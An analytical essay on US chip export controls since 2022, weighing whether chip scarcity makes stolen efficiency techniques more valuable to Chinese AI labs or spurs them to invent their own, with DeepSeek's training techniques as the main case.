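# Chip export controls and the value of algorithmic efficiency to Chinese AI labs

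## Chip controls, compute and algorithmic efficiency

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the advanced chips that companies use to build and run AI models. Analysts disagree about how this affects the value of efficiency techniques, which achieve the same model performance with less computing power or memory. The question is whether a shortage of chips makes these techniques more worth stealing from American labs or makes Chinese labs more likely to invent them.

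The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, restricts China's access to chips, the tools for making them and, since November 2026, computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The restrictions aim to limit the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier AI, military or civilian, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. These companies include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Their best models trail the American frontier by several months or more, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

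### What compute does

Compute is the computing power used for AI models, measured in operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) or in chips. A lab uses it for training, serving users and experiments. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit data. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips need fast links between them because they constantly exchange results. Serving users takes little compute per request, but the total grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. A lab can spread this work over many sites and do part of it on older chips. In experiments, researchers train small and medium-sized models to see whether a new method works and whether it still works at a larger size. The compute used for this is called research compute. Most new efficiency techniques come from these experiments.

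A lab can have enough compute for one use and too little for another. A company with a single large, well-connected cluster can finish a frontier training run and then lack the chips to serve the model to everyone who wants it. A company with the same number of chips scattered over a dozen small sites has the opposite problem. The type of chip also matters. The H20, which the American designer Nvidia made for the Chinese market, is slow at the arithmetic that dominates training but has fast memory, which suits serving. Training, serving and research also compete for chips, so a popular product can take them away from research. A technique's value therefore depends on which use is short of compute. Halving the memory each user's request takes up helps a lab that cannot meet demand a lot, but it helps a lab whose next training run is too big for its cluster much less.

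### Effective compute and the pace of efficiency gains

Researchers put chips and methods on one scale with the notion of effective compute:

E = A × C

C is the compute a lab actually uses, and A is the efficiency of its methods relative to some baseline. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which C would have to grow to match the technique's improvement. If this gain is 3, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the technique yields as good a model as a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without it. The formula is a simplification because A is not a single number for scale-dependent techniques, which bring larger gains when a lab applies them to more compute.

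The current central estimate of how fast A grows comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which found that the training compute required for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues placed 179 models on a common capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They modeled capability as k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the rate at which capability rises with log F, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe, so differences in capability within a generation should reflect compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute required for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168),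 or roughly 6.

That figure is very uncertain, mostly because of k. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold yearly gain and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one, and the full range is from 1 (no gain) to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. They also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this.

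Earlier forecasts commonly assumed that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, treats this as too conservative. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Published estimates for the main training phase range from 1.1 to 300. The author also suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, much of the difference between strong and weak labs comes from their datasets and how they produce them, and comparatively little from the design of their models.

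### What can leak from a lab

An American lab can lose its advantage by three routes, and each leaves the recipient with a different need for chips.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights file gets the model without paying for the training run, but still needs compute to serve it. The weights also reveal only part of how the lab made them, so they are of limited help in building the next model.

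An algorithmic secret is an unpublished technique or research finding that would help another lab build better models. It can leave a lab in a document, in code or in the memory of an employee who changes jobs. In the formula above, a stolen secret raises A but not C. The recipient still needs chips for its own training run, but each chip does more. Knowing which ideas failed is also valuable because the recipient can skip those experiments.

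Distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, doesn't require stealing files, because labs sell those outputs to customers. It can also greatly reduce the compute needed for training. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early case in which a smaller model kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. But the teacher must be trained first, so a lab that relies on distillation depends on someone else's compute. The legal position is less clear than for stolen files. American officials have warned that some forms of distillation could violate intellectual property protections, according to International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026).

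### The controls since 2022

The first rule, from October 2022, required a license to export the most capable AI chips, and the equipment for making advanced chips, to anywhere in China. It covered Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large models. Enforcement was imperfect even for state bodies. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a contract for four A100s that a state-owned institute under China's industry ministry awarded to a supplier outside Nvidia's authorized network. Nvidia meanwhile designed the A800 and H800, variants that stayed just inside the limits. Chinese companies acquired about 790,000 of these, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

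In October 2023 BIS closed that route. It kept the China-wide license requirement, changed the technical parameters that determine which chips it covers, and required exporters to notify the government about certain chips just below the new thresholds, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have also needed a license to ship advanced chips to any firm with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the firm is located, a rule BIS restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Chinese company that could not buy chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia could still rent them from a Malaysian owner.

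The December 2024 rule restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that supply an AI processor with the data it needs to run. Chinese chipmakers had relied on foreign suppliers for this memory. A forecast in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the compute output of Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

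US policy then tightened in early 2025 before loosening again. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that would also have controlled exports of certain model weights. In April the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed specifically to comply with the earlier rules, as CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* noted at the time. In May the administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and by July it had agreed to license H20 sales.

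A larger concession followed with the H200, a much stronger chip. From January 15, 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for export licenses with case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The conditions are strict on paper. An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment, and the applicant must give BIS a list of remote users from China and several other countries. The total computing power exported may not exceed half of the total that the supplier's American customers receive from the same products. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists this cap among the certifications exporters must make.

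The newest rule, on rented compute, took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) presented it as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on, and linked data centers count as one. Citing Reuters, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) converts this to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. That is low compared with the roughly 25,000 chips, of an older type, that CSIS says were used to train GPT-4.

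Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Recommendation systems for shopping and social media can qualify for an exception. The rule also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes American-owned operations. It makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for designers that BIS has not approved. According to Morrison Foerster, it also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export classification for model weights. That classification was the only one written for trained models. Chinese developers expect the rental limits to slow their releases.

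### How large the compute gap is

The compute gap is the ratio of the compute available to American labs to the compute available to Chinese ones. No one can measure it directly, and most estimates compare whole countries. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, puts the ratio at between six and seven in 2027 if enforcement isn't tightened further. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can access. Other published figures range from about three to well over ten, mostly because they count different things.

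At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned slightly more than 5 percent of the compute in all the major AI chips bought worldwide over the past few years, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. But Chinese labs also use chips that they do not own and chips that appear in no sales record. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that about 24 percent of Chinese AI compute came from data centers abroad and about 22 percent from smuggled chips, as 정 reports. It projected that the total would reach the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s by the end of 2026.

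Smuggled chips are the most uncertain part of any estimate of China's total compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations document only the low end of that range. Two analysts writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to check the total by estimating it separately and comparing results only at the end. One added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented Western capacity and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated the workloads that Chinese AI has to run and got 2.8 million. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the second analyst admits to a good deal of guesswork and says both could be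 wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Chip quality also affects the ratio of US to Chinese compute. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025. This threefold lead excludes smuggled chips and foreign clouds, and it counts weak and strong chips equally. The usual way to correct for quality is to convert each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this method, which it takes from Epoch AI. On that measure, Huawei's Ascend 910C equals 0.76 of an H100 and Nvidia's B200 and B300 each equal about 2.5, so it takes more than three 910Cs to match one of these Nvidia chips. In a text published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith puts the difference between the two companies' best chips at five to eight times.

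He also cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI compute in 2026 as the United States. The estimate covers only one year's output, so it is far lower than China's share of the chips already in use. It still shows that Chinese labs depend heavily on foreign chips, whether bought, rented or smuggled, so enforcement could change the compute gap substantially.

National totals may be the wrong thing to compare. CSIS argues that it matters more whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one lab to match an American training run. It judged that China could do so at the scale of about 100,000 chips, then the size of the largest American cluster. American clusters have since grown. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner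 Mongolia, probably one of the largest in China, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much, so the gap between the biggest sites is roughly double the gap between the countries.

Even a site's or a company's compute is an imperfect measure of a lab's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, and much of Google's compute is unavailable to its own lab, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it out or uses it elsewhere, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains. Much of the world's AI compute serves no frontier lab, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A sixfold national lead could therefore mean a larger or smaller lead for the researchers building the models.

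The controls account for only part of the gap, and Chinese labs would still have fewer chips than US labs if Washington lifted every restriction. Brookings attributes the shortage at Chinese labs, especially startups, to limited capital as well as export rules. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

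A sixfold gap is also about the size of one year's efficiency gains, by Ho and colleagues' central estimate. A lab with a sixth of a rival's training compute could therefore match the rival's current model a year from now without adding chips, if by then it had every method the frontier labs had.

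## The case that scarce chips make stolen techniques more valuable

Some supporters of chip controls think the controls make Chinese labs more tempted to steal the frontier labs' methods. Jason Matheny, the head of the American research organization RAND, told WIRED that chip controls had increased Chinese developers' need to steal AI software. He also compared the cost of a cyberattack with the cost of a model. A thief who copies a finished model avoids the cost of training it. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, a RAND researcher, cites an estimate of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and training costs have risen steeply since.

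In *Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Matheny (2023) asked for chip controls and for cybersecurity requirements at the leading AI labs. He feared that an adversary would develop new cyber weapons or bioweapons with a stolen American model, or with one it had built on American chips. His remark to WIRED links the two policies, because a country that can't get the chips has more reason to steal the models, but he did not conclude that the United States should drop the controls.

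### From model weights to techniques

Matheny was speaking largely about model weights. His testimony mentions stolen models but not stolen techniques, and he co-wrote an interim report on protecting weights that RAND published in 2023. Chip controls make stolen weights more valuable because a lab with fewer chips for training gains more by skipping the training run. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, called the theft of weights a shortcut in *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a ChinaTalk interview from around the start of 2025.

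A stolen technique offers no such shortcut, so extending Matheny's argument to techniques requires another reason to steal them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that a technique can improve every model the thief builds from then on, whereas stolen weights are one finished model. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it further. A lab that had stolen this method before its inventors published it would not have gained a usable model, but it could have made each of its later language models much more useful.

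Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that stolen techniques can let a rival "leapfrog resource constraints". Their main example is DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models were competitive with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite using about a tenth of the compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this success partly to algorithmic innovations but do not claim that DeepSeek stole them, so the example is good evidence that better methods can make up for missing chips but weak evidence for theft.

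### How blocked demand could move to theft

A company that needs more compute would normally buy or rent more chips, but Chinese labs cannot buy them freely. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on chip shipments, according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. In May 2025, a vice-president at Tencent's cloud unit also called limited chips and computing resources the company's most severe problem.

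Liang's statement doesn't hold for every Chinese lab. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese startups MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Some of that difference is due to a lack of money. A lab with little money also wants techniques that save compute, but chip controls are only part of the reason.

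An efficiency technique multiplies the work a lab can do with the chips it already has. A lab with 20,000 chips that obtains a technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 3 can do the work of 60,000. An American lab could get the same result by buying another 40,000 chips, so the technique is worth no more to it than the price of those chips and the cost of running them. A Chinese lab may be unable to buy 40,000 more chips at any price, or may have to smuggle them and risk losing them. It should therefore be willing to pay more for the technique or take more risk to get it. But a lab with ten times as many chips gets ten times as much extra compute from the same technique, so it isn't obvious which lab values it more.

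Ideas are also much easier to move than chips. A shipment of 40,000 chips needs a seller, export papers, a route and a data center with enough power, and officials can intervene at any of these points. A technique may fit into a few lines of code or a short explanation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with 20 experts, who said that even the most important ideas in the field could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Their example is the attention mechanism, which lets a language model relate each word to the others in a text. They found no strong correlation between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect.

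These points suggest that when the United States blocks chip purchases, some of the demand moves to theft. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, similarly says that Chinese developers and the Communist Party have tried to overcome the controls by getting chips in other ways and by using industrial espionage and distillation. Lohn (2026), in congressional testimony, also lists weights, algorithms and know-how alongside chips among the things China may want to steal.

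If scarce chips make stolen techniques more valuable, the November 2026 limits on rented compute should lead to more attempts to steal techniques from American labs. But the limits could equally lead to more smuggling or domestic chip production. How much theft increases depends on how its cost and risk compare with those of the alternatives, and the argument does not settle that comparison.

Supporters of this view often point to distillation, because it saves compute directly. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that Chinese labs use it to extract American companies' trade secrets and to "compensate for their deficit in compute". Chhabra is Anthropic's head of national security. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly wrote in a 2026 blog post, quoted by NDTV, that distillation lets China build "much better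 models than its number of chips would ordinarily enable" and so partly evade the chip bans.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells access to the models it accuses Chinese labs of copying. The reasoning is still sound for distillation, but it applies less well to algorithmic secrets. A lab that distills a model copies much of what the model can do without necessarily learning how its developer trained it. Heavy distillation therefore shows that Chinese labs want substitutes for compute, but it doesn't show that they will break into American labs to get them, and it may even reduce their need to do so.

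### How much a secret could be worth

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that stealing American labs' algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. If the labs could keep their secrets until they built artificial general intelligence (AGI), he thought the advantage could reach a factor of 10 to 100. By comparison, he guessed that chip controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese labs about threefold. He supported the controls, but thought it made little sense to accept their drawbacks while leaking secrets worth just as much.

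Aschenbrenner assumed that compute efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2 times, each year. At that rate, one year of leaked progress would offset a threefold rise in the cost of compute. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, about seven months of leaked progress would be enough. This calculation leaves out any limit on how many chips a lab can get, whatever the price.

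The factor of 10 to 100 depends on how far ahead American labs are in their methods. At Aschenbrenner's rate, a tenfold advantage requires two years of progress that nobody in China learns about or matches, and a hundredfold advantage requires four. He expected American labs to be years ahead by default, and he counted on further gains from methods that make better use of a trained model. If Chinese labs are only six months behind in their methods, then even at the rate of sixfold a year, the secrets they lack are worth a factor of only about 2.4, though that is still a lot of chips. The gap between the two countries' best models doesn't directly measure the gap in methods, because distillation and a shortage of compute also affect Chinese models.

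Aschenbrenner also had in mind techniques that no number of chips could replace. He expected labs to run out of training text, after which a larger cluster would not produce a better model without a new approach. That approach might be based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or on data that models generate themselves. Such an approach soon arrived with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, but any secret behind it was short-lived, because DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025.

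Aschenbrenner claimed that leaked secrets can cancel the effect of chip controls. Unlike Matheny, he did not claim that the controls cause the leaks. He thought China might eventually build larger clusters than the United States, and he considered the secrets just as dangerous in that case. His numbers are therefore a reason to protect techniques whether or not chips are scarce. Scarcity is a cause of theft only in the displacement argument.

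Amodei said in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that many individual secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He did not explain the figure, but it is plausible for a large lab. A technique that halves the compute needed for a $200 million training run saves $100 million the first time the lab uses it. Amodei was sure that people were trying to steal such secrets and said that they "may be succeeding", though he described no case.

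He also argued that chip controls matter however efficient a lab's methods are, because the lab still gets a better model by using more chips. If a new technique makes a billion-dollar training run produce a much better model, keeping an adversary from carrying out such a run becomes more important. By this reasoning, a stolen technique makes every chip in China more useful, including the smuggled ones, so the United States has to protect both its techniques and its chips.

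### Tightening lab security along with chip controls

American labs should therefore tighten their security whenever Washington tightens chip controls. Heim told ChinaTalk that leakage of the labs' intellectual property "completely undermines American export controls", and that the labs would eventually need government help against foreign states. The plan Amodei described in March 2025 also combined strict chip controls with more federal help against espionage. In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, Covino and Delaney argue that chip controls help sustain America's lead, but that America can keep it only by safeguarding its models. In their full article in The Cipher Brief, they warn that Chinese developers could bypass the controls by distilling a stolen, unreleased model into smaller and cheaper ones.

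A new chip rule can take effect within weeks and raise the incentive to steal, but improving security takes longer. Aschenbrenner thought that protecting weights against a determined state would take years and require new hardware and redesigned clusters. He argued that techniques needed protection even sooner because labs were already developing the methods they would use to build AGI. If chip controls do increase theft, labs would have to improve their security before a new rule arrives. According to CSET, the Georgetown University research center, Lohn proposed a way to make them do so. He told Congress to demand assurances that AI developers can protect their technology before giving them public support such as financing, energy or regulatory relief.

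Techniques also need different protection than weights do. A lab can keep a weights file on a few guarded servers, but its researchers have to discuss techniques to do their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing up knowledge so that few people know all of an important method. Aschenbrenner estimated that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, while probably only dozens needed the key details of any one breakthrough. At the highest of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' five security levels, staff would work in isolated facilities, undergo government-standard vetting and accept limits on travel and communication.

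Such measures slow research down. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Heim for ChinaTalk, objected that the best labs owe much of their success to open discussion among their staff and to recruits from around the world, including China. He also doubted that any organization could keep its secrets from the Chinese state indefinitely. Aschenbrenner replied to the first point that the country is better off with secret research at 90 percent of full speed than with full-speed research that rivals immediately copy. That is convincing only if the security works, because if the secrets leak anyway, the country has slowed its research for no benefit.

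### What the argument assumes

Chip controls may make a Chinese lab want efficiency techniques more, but a stolen technique helps only if it works on the lab's own hardware. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that a stolen model would be fairly easy to run but much harder to use for developing the next one, because its makers had optimized it for a different cluster. Techniques can have the same problem. One that relies on fast links between the latest Nvidia chips may help little on older chips or Huawei's, which are the chips a lab under chip controls is most likely to have.

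A lab that steals a technique must also be able to reproduce it. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, asked in the same interview as Heim whether algorithmic improvements are like recipes that anyone can copy or depend on experience that nobody has written down. Chipmaking depends heavily on such experience, so stolen blueprints for a chipmaking machine are not enough to build one. Heim thought such experience mattered less in AI because the field is young. If he is wrong, a Chinese lab would gain more from hiring an American lab's engineers than from stealing its documents.

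Stealing a technique may gain a thief little if an American lab is about to describe it in a paper or release a product that reveals it, because the thief only gets it sooner. Leading American labs now publish far less about their methods than they did before GPT-4, so their secrets last longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still expect some techniques to give an advantage for only weeks, and others for years.

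Finally, the lab must not be close to finding the technique on its own. A secret is worth a dangerous operation if it would save a Chinese lab two years of research, but not if the lab's own researchers would find it next month. Chip controls could also lead a lab to find such techniques sooner, because a lab that is short of compute has good reason to assign researchers to reducing how much it needs.

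## The case that scarce chips make Chinese labs more inventive

Other analysts think that a shortage of chips leads Chinese labs to invent efficiency techniques. This view spread in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, which it had reportedly trained cheaply. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) concluded that "scarcity fosters innovation". It argued that engineers with plenty of compute feel little pressure to use it well, while DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not get better models just by adding more chips. Brookings expected China to have both the hardware and the efficient methods once it could make its own leading chips.

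John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET were more cautious. In a piece for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, they wrote that limits on compute "likely catalysed some of these innovations", and gave memory management and the use of synthetic data as examples.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that the controls could help Chinese companies take the lead in developing AI chips, and has pointed out that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China, according to the Internet Governance Project. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument because it loses sales whenever Washington tightens the controls. Huawei's chairman has thanked the United States for encouraging Chinese firms to invest in research, as Tom's Hardware reports, but Huawei also benefits when its customers can't buy from Nvidia. Beijing has added to the shortage by ordering companies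 to buy domestic chips and telling customs officers to stop shipments of the H200, so some of the scarcity would remain even if Washington dropped its rules.

### When scarcity leads to invention

Induced innovation is economists' term for invention aimed at saving a scarce or expensive input. John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. But scarcity could also discourage invention, because an invention that improves an input has few uses if producers can get only a little of it.

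Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, built a model with both effects. Scarcity raises the price of whatever producers make with the scarce input, which makes improving that input more rewarding. Acemoglu calls this the price effect. The market size effect works the other way, because an improvement to an abundant input has more uses. The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with the other. In the long run,

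N₁ / N₂ ∝ (Z₁ / Z₂)^(σ − 1)

Z₁ and Z₂ are the supplies of the two inputs, and N₁ and N₂ are the levels of technology that make each input more productive. Suppose the first input is chips, the second is researchers, and controls cut chips per researcher to a quarter of the earlier level. If σ is 0.5, the ratio of chip-improving technology to researcher-improving technology doubles. If σ is 2, that ratio falls to a quarter of its earlier level. Research turns toward the scarce input only if σ is below 1, meaning the inputs are poor substitutes.

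Researchers can't train a large AI model without chips, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and labor is probably low, which supports the scarcity argument. But a lab can often replace one kind of chip with another, so σ between restricted and available chips may be well above 1. In that case, the economic model predicts that labs will work on getting more out of the chips they can still buy.

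A historical case shows the second pattern. *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2014) studies British cotton mills during the US Civil War, when a Union blockade cut off most cotton from the American South. In 1860, the United States supplied 77 percent of Britain's cotton and India 17 percent. Indian cotton was lower in quality and hard to clean. Patents for the three types of machine that mattered most for preparing it rose sharply compared with patents for other cotton-spinning technology. Simple improvements came within the first year of the war and more advanced machines later, with a peak after three years. By Hanlon's estimate, the waste from processing Indian cotton fell by 19 to 30 percent between 1862 and 1868.

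The mills' inventors made inferior Indian cotton usable rather than finding ways to stretch the American supply. As their machines spread, the price of Indian cotton recovered relative to American cotton, even though Indian cotton had become much more abundant. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton were too minor to attract much invention, and their relative prices did not recover. This is good evidence that a supply shock can redirect research within a few years. The nearest equivalent in AI would be work on getting more out of Huawei's chips or weaker Nvidia ones.

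Acemoglu (2010) later showed, in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, that a shortage of workers encourages new technology if the technology makes an additional worker less valuable, and discourages it if the technology makes an additional worker more valuable. For chips, the effect depends on how a lab values effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency (A) multiplied by physical compute (C). If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho and colleagues assumed, then log(A × C) = log A + log C. A new technique therefore adds the same capability however many chips the lab has, and it doesn't change how much capability one more chip would add. If the lab also values every unit of capability equally, scarcity neither encourages nor discourages inventing such techniques.

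Theory therefore can't settle whether chip controls make Chinese labs more inventive. The labs' techniques are better evidence. If controls led to a technique, work on it should have started after the limit it addresses. The case that they did is stronger if labs with plenty of chips had no use for the same saving, or if the design makes sense only on restricted chips.

### Working around slow links between chips

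DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Nvidia had made the H800 for China by weakening its H100. DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that Nvidia reduced the speed of NVLink, the connection between chips in the same server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second "for regulatory compliance".

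Slow links are a particular problem for V3 because it is a mixture-of-experts model, with specialized subnetworks, called experts, spread across different chips. V3 processes each token (a word or piece of a word) with 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time, so training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters. But in every layer that has experts, the system has to send each token's data to the right chips and then collect the results.

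DeepSeek dealt with this in several steps:

1. It avoided tensor parallelism in training. This common method splits individual calculations across several chips, which then have to exchange partial results constantly over NVLink.
2. It divided the model's layers into 16 consecutive stages on different chips, so that data passes from one stage to the next. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs the forward pass for one small batch of data, in which the model makes predictions, with the backward pass for another, in which it learns from its errors. While the chips calculate for one batch, they transfer data for the other.
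3. It limited how far a token can travel. The experts were spread over eight servers, and without a limit a token might have to go to all eight. DeepSeek allowed at most four. The system sends a token to each of these servers once, over the slower network between servers, and NVLink then passes it on to the right chips inside.
4. It reserved up to 20 of each chip's processing units for moving data, at the price of having fewer for calculation.

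DeepSeek reported that these transfers could take place entirely during calculation, so they added no delay. DualPipe uses extra memory because it feeds batches in from both ends of the sequence of stages, which requires two copies of the model's parameters. Other researchers later found that feeding batches in from both ends was unnecessary, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

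Of all DeepSeek's techniques, this set has the clearest connection to chip controls. Zhao and colleagues say they dropped tensor parallelism because of the H800's limited NVLink speed, and the H800 exists only because of the 2022 rule. The timing also fits, since V3 appeared about two years after the rule and inventors in Hanlon's study took one to three years to respond.

Even here, only part of the work depends on the restriction. The four-server limit reduces traffic on the network between servers, which Nvidia did not slow down. On an H800, NVLink is about four times as fast as one chip's connection to that network. On an H100 with the same network, it would be about nine times as fast, so sending a token once and forwarding it inside the server would still make sense. By 2021, before the controls, Google researchers had described how to spread experts over many chips, and several research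 groups have worked on overlapping communication with calculation. A lab with H100s would have less need for these methods, but they would still save it time.

DeepSeek has since dropped its limit on the number of servers per token, according to its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It now divides the experts into small groups called waves. While the chips calculate for one wave, they receive the data for the next and send back the results of the previous one. In tests on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, this made ordinary serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives without such overlap. DeepSeek calculates that the larger V4 model needs one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second to keep communication from delaying computation. Links faster than that bring little benefit. Export controls that slow the links between chips therefore become less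 effective as labs get better at scheduling.

Scheduling doesn't fully remove the disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues estimated how fast V3 could answer a user if communication were the main limit. The maximum was about 67 tokens per second with the network cards DeepSeek used, and would be about 1,200 with Nvidia's GB200 system, which links 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second. Neither speed was measured, but the eighteenfold difference suggests how much a lab loses by not having the best hardware.

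### Training with 8-bit numbers

When DeepSeek built V3, most labs trained their models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers, which take half as much memory and half as long to send. But 8 bits can represent only a few distinct values, and a single very large number can force the system to use a scale on which small numbers round to zero.

DeepSeek addressed this by dividing the numbers passing through the model into groups of 128 and the model's weights into blocks of 128 by 128, each with its own scaling factor. An outlier then reduces precision only within its own group or block. Nvidia's chips also lose precision when they add up many 8-bit products, so DeepSeek used more precise addition. On test models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the relative loss of accuracy compared with 16-bit training was less than 0.25 percent.

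Chip controls had less to do with DeepSeek-V3's use of 8-bit training. The H800 has slower links than the H100 and slower 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use and AI training mostly doesn't. Zhao and colleagues mention no cut to its 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia had built support for 8-bit training into its software well before V3, mainly for customers who could buy any chip they wanted. Zhao and colleagues say no open-source large model had been trained this way before V3, but American labs may have used the technique in models whose methods they didn't publish.

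The number of chips is a more plausible link between the controls and 8-bit training. DeepSeek's network could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". That gave it a strong reason to get more from each chip. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster, and would have taken longer with 16-bit numbers. So the controls may have made 8-bit training more urgent for DeepSeek without being the reason anyone developed it.

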